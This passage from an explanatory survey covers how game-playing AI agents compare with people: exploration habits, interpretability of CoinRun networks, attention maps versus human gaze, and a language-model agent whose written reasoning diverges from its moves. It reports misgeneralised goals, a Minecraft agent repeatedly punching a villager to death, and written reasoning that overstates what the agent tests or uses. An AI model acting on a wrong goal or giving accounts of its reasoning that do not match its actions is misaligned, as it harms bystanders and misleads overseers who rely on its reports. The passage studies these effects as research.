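| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 35% | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and brewed it over and over, so it was right most of the time but learned almost nothing else. People worked through all the potions, although nobody paid them extra for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception among the models, switched potions about as often as people and learned nearly every recipe, but its runs differed less from one another than people did.

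The pattern remained when the researchers replaced all the names with invented words, which suggests that semantic cues did not cause it. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step made it even more repetitive. GPT-5.4, a later model, used the same web page as the human participants and still chose the same potion again 84% of the time. These models are now well behind the best ones, and Gemini's result suggests that the difference from people may not last.

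Molinaro and colleagues also tested a bias that makes people lose points. In a fishing game, the player fills a net with one kind of animal and loses the catch by switching to another. People stay with their first choice too long, even when switching would earn more points. The score is how much better switching must be before a player is equally likely to switch or stay, and the best possible player would score 0. People averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49 and Qwen3 32B 2.67, with neither model significantly different from people. GPT-5 stayed even longer than people did, scoring 4.55, while Centaur switched too early, scoring −1.68. Gemini's bias toward staying looks human, and the model had no training on the game during the experiment. But the original players' data were already public, so Gemini may have learned the bias from records of people playing this game.

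## Whether human-made games produce agents that people can interpret

Comparing moves does not show why an agent made them. Researchers with access to the agent's network can investigate this more directly by looking inside it for the signal that a choice depends on.

Interpreting an agent's network in a strict sense is much harder than describing what the agent does. Anyone who watches a *CoinRun* agent can say that it jumps over a saw to get to the coin, because the designer drew things that people have names for. The same description seemed to fit agents that ran past the coin when researchers later moved it. To interpret the network, a researcher has to find the part that tracks the saw, predict how the agent will behave without that part, and then remove it and check the prediction.

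### Reading a *CoinRun* network

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues analyzed a convolutional network that had played *CoinRun* for about 2 billion steps. The network had no memory and chose each action from a single small image. It also produced a value estimate, which was roughly its predicted chance of finishing the level, since the coin at the end was the only reward. The network failed about one level in 200.

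To find out which parts of the picture affected the estimate, the researchers used attribution, which divides a network's output among the internal signals that produced it:

attribution of a signal = its strength × average slope of the estimate as all signals rise together from zero to their actual strengths

The slope is how much the estimate changes when that one signal changes slightly. Averaging the slope matters because a signal's effect can level off. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.2 as a coin signal goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. On a screen where the signal is at 1, the slope is zero, so a method that used only this slope would give the coin no credit. The average slope over the whole path from 0 to 1 is 0.2, so the coin gets credit for the 0.2 rise.

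The researchers applied this to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels that each respond to some pattern in the picture. They used a standard statistical method to group the channels' attributions into a few features, then labelled each feature by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most. One feature responded to coins, another to saws, a third to enemies moving left, and a fourth to both enemies moving right and the agent's own character.

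These labels helped explain some odd behaviour. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. At another it dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the crouching grey-blue character activated the saw feature.

The researchers then edited the network's weights so that a chosen feature no longer reached the next layer. They tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed. The table shows the percentage of levels failed for each reason:

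| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the saw feature made the agent run into saws about 34 times as often and left its other skills intact. This is strong evidence that the network used the feature to avoid saws. (Enemies can turn round, which probably explains why removing the left-moving feature also led to some collisions with enemies moving right.)

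But the edited agent still avoided saws much better than the original agent avoided invisible ones, so the network must have been detecting saws in other ways that the researchers had not found. When they repeated the edit, they could not make the agent more than about half blind to saws without damaging its other abilities.

### The diversity hypothesis

Features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised small arrangements of coloured pixels, and later ones responded to mixtures of objects that the researchers couldn't decipher. The readable layer registers where objects are, and *CoinRun* randomises those positions from level to level. Hilton and colleagues suspected a connection and proposed the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that readable features of a given kind, such as object detectors, will usually appear when the training levels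 vary enough in the corresponding respect, and not otherwise.

The researchers reasoned that a network can predict reward without recognising coins if it can memorise levels. With only 100 levels, a distinctive patch of background can indicate how many steps are left, which predicts the reward as well as the coin does. Memorising 100,000 levels is impractical, so the network does better by detecting objects that mean the same thing in every level. The researchers did not expect variety alone to be enough, since an object also has to matter for the task.

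To test this, they trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of eight features in each network were interpretable, that is, whether each feature responded consistently to the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The averages were as follows:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
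|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed over 99% of its training levels, so the training scores did not show the difference. In the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly until the end of each level, as if the network had memorised the time remaining. The network's features also often picked out irrelevant background objects.

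The ratings are much less reliable than the test scores. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They weren't told how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". Still, the rise from about 15% to about 85% is probably too large for disagreement between raters to explain fully.

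All the networks trained on the same art, including coins that a person would recognize, whether they had 100 levels or 100,000. Human-style art was therefore not enough to produce features that people could interpret. The variety of layouts made the difference, and a program generated those layouts.

The experiment doesn't show whether the art contributed anything. A network trained on 100,000 levels full of nonsense shapes might develop equally consistent detectors, but a person would first have to learn which shapes are deadly. Familiar drawings may therefore help people label a network's features more than they change the features themselves. The researchers did retrain the agent with computer-generated pictures of the objects, but they did so hoping to improve a technique that gradually turns random noise into the image that most strongly activates part of a network. The technique still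 produced only featureless clouds of colour. They suspect this is because a few pixels are enough to identify an object in *CoinRun*.

### Readable features and wrong goals

Later studies test parts of this hypothesis, but none described here repeats the whole experiment. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) reports that agents in several other games also generalised better after training on more levels. The gap between their training and test scores almost disappeared at about 1,000 levels. This supports the link between variety and generalisation, but not the link between generalisation and readable features.

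Agents may not always need varied levels to generalise. *Witness* (2026) found that training on fixed sets of puzzle levels also improved results on new boards with the same rules, so the researchers decided they didn't need more varied levels. If a model can generalise without varied levels, it would be worth checking whether people can also interpret its features.

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict the reward for a move in *CoinRun* rather than to play the game. The networks had low error on test data, but they did not adequately represent the relevant features and predicted reward badly in unfamiliar situations. When Filan searched for the input with the highest predicted reward, the result was a pattern of high-contrast shapes with a predicted reward of 724, although a coin is worth 10. The interpretability tools did not reveal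 what the networks were computing. One possible reason is that predicting the reward only requires recognising when the character reaches the coin, whereas playing also requires keeping track of saws and enemies.

Features can also be readable in an agent that has learned the wrong goal. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a network trained on computer-generated mazes and found features for walls and pathways, but the agent still tended to head for the top right corner. A researcher who finds that a network detects walls knows what it can use to find a route, but not what goal it has learned.

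Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, looked at whole situations instead of single objects. They asked whether an agent's network groups screens by what is happening in them, using four games from Procgen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels that includes a version of *CoinRun*. They trained a PPO agent together with an added module that reduces the network's internal description of each screen to two numbers, keeping similar descriptions close together. The module then assigns each screen to the nearest of eight points, and the screens assigned to one point form a cluster.

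People could name most of the clusters. In *Ninja*, where the character jumps from ledge to ledge towards a mushroom on the far right, the researchers described one cluster as walking along a ledge and preparing to jump to a higher one. Fifteen raters each watched clips from two games. On a five-point scale, they gave average scores between 4.1 and 4.5 to statements that the clips in each cluster showed the same skill, that the clips matched the cluster's description, and that the skills helped explain the AI's decisions.

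The clusters reflected more than visual similarity. In *Ninja*, the average pixel distance between a screen and its cluster's average image was 142 with a trained network and 88 with an untrained one, so training had put screens that looked quite different into the same cluster.

But some of the names did not identify what determined the cluster. One *Ninja* cluster was described as "moves towards the right edge of the scene and touches the mushroom", but Zhang and colleagues noticed that an agent entered it when the wall on the right came into view, whether or not there was a mushroom. In one level, the agent paced back and forth on a ledge near the wall for a long time with no mushroom in sight. In *Jumper*, a game about finding a carrot in a cave, several clusters seemed to be about reaching the carrot, but a screen stayed in the same cluster when the researchers erased the carrot from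 it. The agent was probably relying on the small radar in the corner, which shows the carrot's direction and distance.

The raters' agreement is therefore good evidence that the behaviour is easy to describe, but weak evidence that their descriptions identify the cue the agent uses. People may have found "touches the mushroom" natural because the game is about the mushroom. These results also don't test the diversity hypothesis, because all the agents trained on the full range of levels. The module influences the network during training, so it is unclear how much of the grouping would occur without it.

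A newer approach relies less on raters. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a network that rewrites a game agent's internal signals as a list in which only a few entries are active at a time. The researchers score each entry by how precisely it matches a concept they defined beforehand, such as which shape the agent picked or which bucket it chose. This makes the scores easier to reproduce, but the method can only find concepts that the researchers thought to define.

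### Where people look and what agents respond to

Researchers can also compare what agents and people pay attention to, to check whether they process a game in the same way. For *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded the eye movements of four amateur players during 117 hours of play across 20 Atari games. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, so players had time to look at everything they needed to. Holding a key down ran the game at a third of normal speed.

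Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared these recordings with PPO agents in six of the games. Since agents get into situations that skilled people avoid, the researchers trained a separate network to predict where a person would look on any screen. To map an agent's attention, they blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much this changed the signals from which the agent chooses its action:

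importance of a region = ½ × ‖signals from the original screen − signals from the blurred screen‖²

Before training, the agents' maps already had a correlation of 0.170 with the predicted human gaze, presumably because even random filters respond to bright or isolated objects. Training raised it to 0.320. For comparison, the gaze predictor had a correlation of 0.562 with real gaze. In *Freeway*, for example, agents gradually came to focus on the chicken they control. An agent's score tended to rise during training as its map became more like human gaze, with an average correlation of 0.81.

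These agents had no human data, so their attention became more human-like through reward alone. This is some evidence that playing human-made games makes agents more like people. But people and agents both have to find the ball in *Breakout* to do well, so the resemblance may come from the demands of the task rather than from a shared expectation about balls.

The agents' attention also depended on how much they valued later rewards. The discount factor, γ, multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for almost nothing, while with γ = 0.9999 it keeps 99% of its value. In *Breakout*, agents with the lower γ focused on the ball, and agents with the higher γ focused on the number of lives left. People rarely look at the number of lives because they can remember it. Gaze therefore doesn't reveal everything a player is using, so a difference between a player's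 gaze and an agent's map doesn't always mean that the player and the agent rely on different information.

Comparing the agents' maps with human gaze helped sort their mistakes. Just before agents lost a life in *Montezuma's Revenge*, their maps were less like human gaze than usual, often because the agents ignored an enemy. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the maps were more like human gaze than usual before a death. In one example, the agent responded to the approaching ghost, as a person would, but still ran into it.

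In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent look around the screen as a person does. The agent sees only one patch of the screen at a time. At each step it chooses both a game action and one of 25 places to look, and it remembers the last four patches. Large eye movements and pauses reduce its reward. Without pausing, it scored 495 in *Asterix*, where non-experts score about 620, but only 20 in *Seaquest*, where they score 156.

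Maps of where the agent looked over the early part of a game were similar to people's, but the order in which it looked at those places differed. In one *Asterix* scene, the agent kept looking at an empty part of the screen while its character was in the opposite corner. People also look ahead to where something is about to happen. They mostly paused in complicated situations, while the agent mostly paused just before losing. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that such maps can hide fundamentally different ways of looking. Even the similarity in the maps may partly result from the design, because the researchers gave the agent human-like limits and adjusted the penalties for pausing and eye movements to match human data.

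An importance map also can't show how an agent uses an object. In *Pong*, these maps mark the ball and both paddles. One agent might estimate the ball's height partly from the ball and partly from the opponent's paddle. Another might track the ball by looking only at the ball, and use the opponent's paddle to aim its return away from the opponent. Blurring that paddle changes both agents' outputs, so their maps can be identical. If the opponent stops moving, though, the first agent may miss the ball, while the second can still return it.

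Attribution has a similar problem when two things always occur together. In *CoinRun*, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the right total, but in the second case attribution would show the wall lowering the estimate. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses and then changing the game to test them.

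### A villager under a tree

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, combined both steps in a study of VPT, the *Minecraft* agent trained on human video and then on reward. They used a version with 250 million parameters. Its network includes a transformer, which uses attention weights to set how much each earlier frame affects the current decision. The network can draw on the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, but the agent takes 3 to 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe.

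Plots of the weights the network gives to each frame suggest how the agent keeps track of its task. At each moment, the network gave high weight to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier key frames, such as one in which a block of stone had just broken or the game had announced a new achievement. The recent frames may indicate what the agent is doing, and the key frames which stage it has reached, though Jucys and colleagues call this interpretation speculative. When they erased the agent's memory at every step, it barely managed to chop one log. This shows that the agent needs earlier frames, but not what the key frames are for.

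They also switched off 8,192 parts of the attention mechanism one at a time, on each of 300 frames. Switching off a single part made a noticeable difference only when the agent was undecided about whether to attack, not when it was almost certain either way. A part that seems to do nothing in such a test may therefore still contribute, with others making up for its loss.

Vision models often recognise objects by incidental features, so the researchers looked for something that VPT might treat as a tree. They placed a villager in brown clothes under green leaves and logs, and used invisible blocks to keep it there. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches. When villagers could run away, the agent usually did not keep attacking them.

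The researchers explain this behavior as the agent mistaking the villager for a tree trunk, though a viewer might describe it as aggression. Importance maps are consistent with their explanation, because they show that from a distance VPT responds more to a tree's leaves than to its trunk. Changing the villager's clothes and the leaves separately would show how much each contributes. The agent had learned from tens of thousands of hours of people chopping trees and copied the action well, but it evidently did not use the same cues as those people to identify trees.

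As a simple fix, the researchers also blocked any attack that the agent was less than 99% certain of. The agent stopped attacking the villager and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass. The researchers compare their work to studying a single rat, since another copy of VPT trained from different random weights might treat the villager differently.

### Rules that a model writes down

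Language-model agents seem easier to interpret because they explain their plans in ordinary words. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) compared what one such agent wrote with what it did. The agent used a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to play ARC-AGI-3 games. It wrote out its reasoning, along with short programs to examine the board or make moves.

In one of these games, LS20, the player can enter the goal only when a key shown in the corner matches the goal's shape, colour and orientation. Stepping on certain floor tiles changes the key. At the start of the third level, the model noticed the new colour tile in all four plays the researchers examined, and once called it a "color wheel". In three of the four, it then walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. In all seven human recordings, the player stepped on the colour tile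 first. The model's text correctly showed what it had noticed, but a reader would have overestimated how well the model could use that information.

The researchers also examined 50 plays in which the model got stuck on a level. The model stated a rule in every one. It properly tested the rule before relying on it in 11 plays, partly tested it in 25 and did not test it in 14. In 32 of the 50 plays, it carried on despite evidence against its rule.

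How often the model tests its rules is less certain than these counts suggest. The readers who classified the plays were themselves AI agents, with access to the games' source code. When a second reading covered 32 of the plays without knowledge of the first results, it found a test in 21 of them, where the first had found one in 8. The researchers measured agreement with kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

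Kappa here was 0.31, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. So although written reasoning is easy to read, even careful readers can disagree about whether it contains a test.

Some of what the model writes does determine its moves. In one LS20 play, it wrote a route-planning program that assumed each move used up four cells of the bar showing how many moves were left. Three of its own measurements contradicted this. The program predicted that a 45-move plan would leave eight cells, but the game ended at move 22. The error is visible in a line of code that the plan depended on, whereas no one can show such a clear link between most features of a game-playing network and its moves. The model's ordinary sentences may not affect its next move.

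Researchers can test that connection by changing the text, much as Hilton and colleagues edited weights. Aioanei and colleagues returned to points where the model had made a mistake and sampled new replies. In a game where a click places a piece, 15 of 32 replies matched the next step of a successful play. When they added a note stating the fact the model had missed, 15 of 16 did. When they instead added general advice to check its work, 3 of 16 did.

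A better next step didn't always lead to a better result. In another game, a bar had briefly turned orange between two of the images shown to the model. Telling the model this raised completions of the level from 9 in 20 attempts to 17 in 20. Similar hints in three other games made no difference, with 14 of 30 attempts succeeding with or without them. When the researchers restarted four failed plays without any help, the model completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts, so anyone who tried a fix just once could easily have credited it with a success that would have happened anyway.

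Finally, the researchers trained the model to check its rules more often. After training, 82% of replies that defined a rule in code also compared the rule with the record of the game, up from 18%. On 30 games not used in training, the model completed 55 levels, down from 141. The typical reply had become more than three times as long under the same time limit, which may explain some of the drop. Every training example included a check, so the examples could not teach the model when to skip one.
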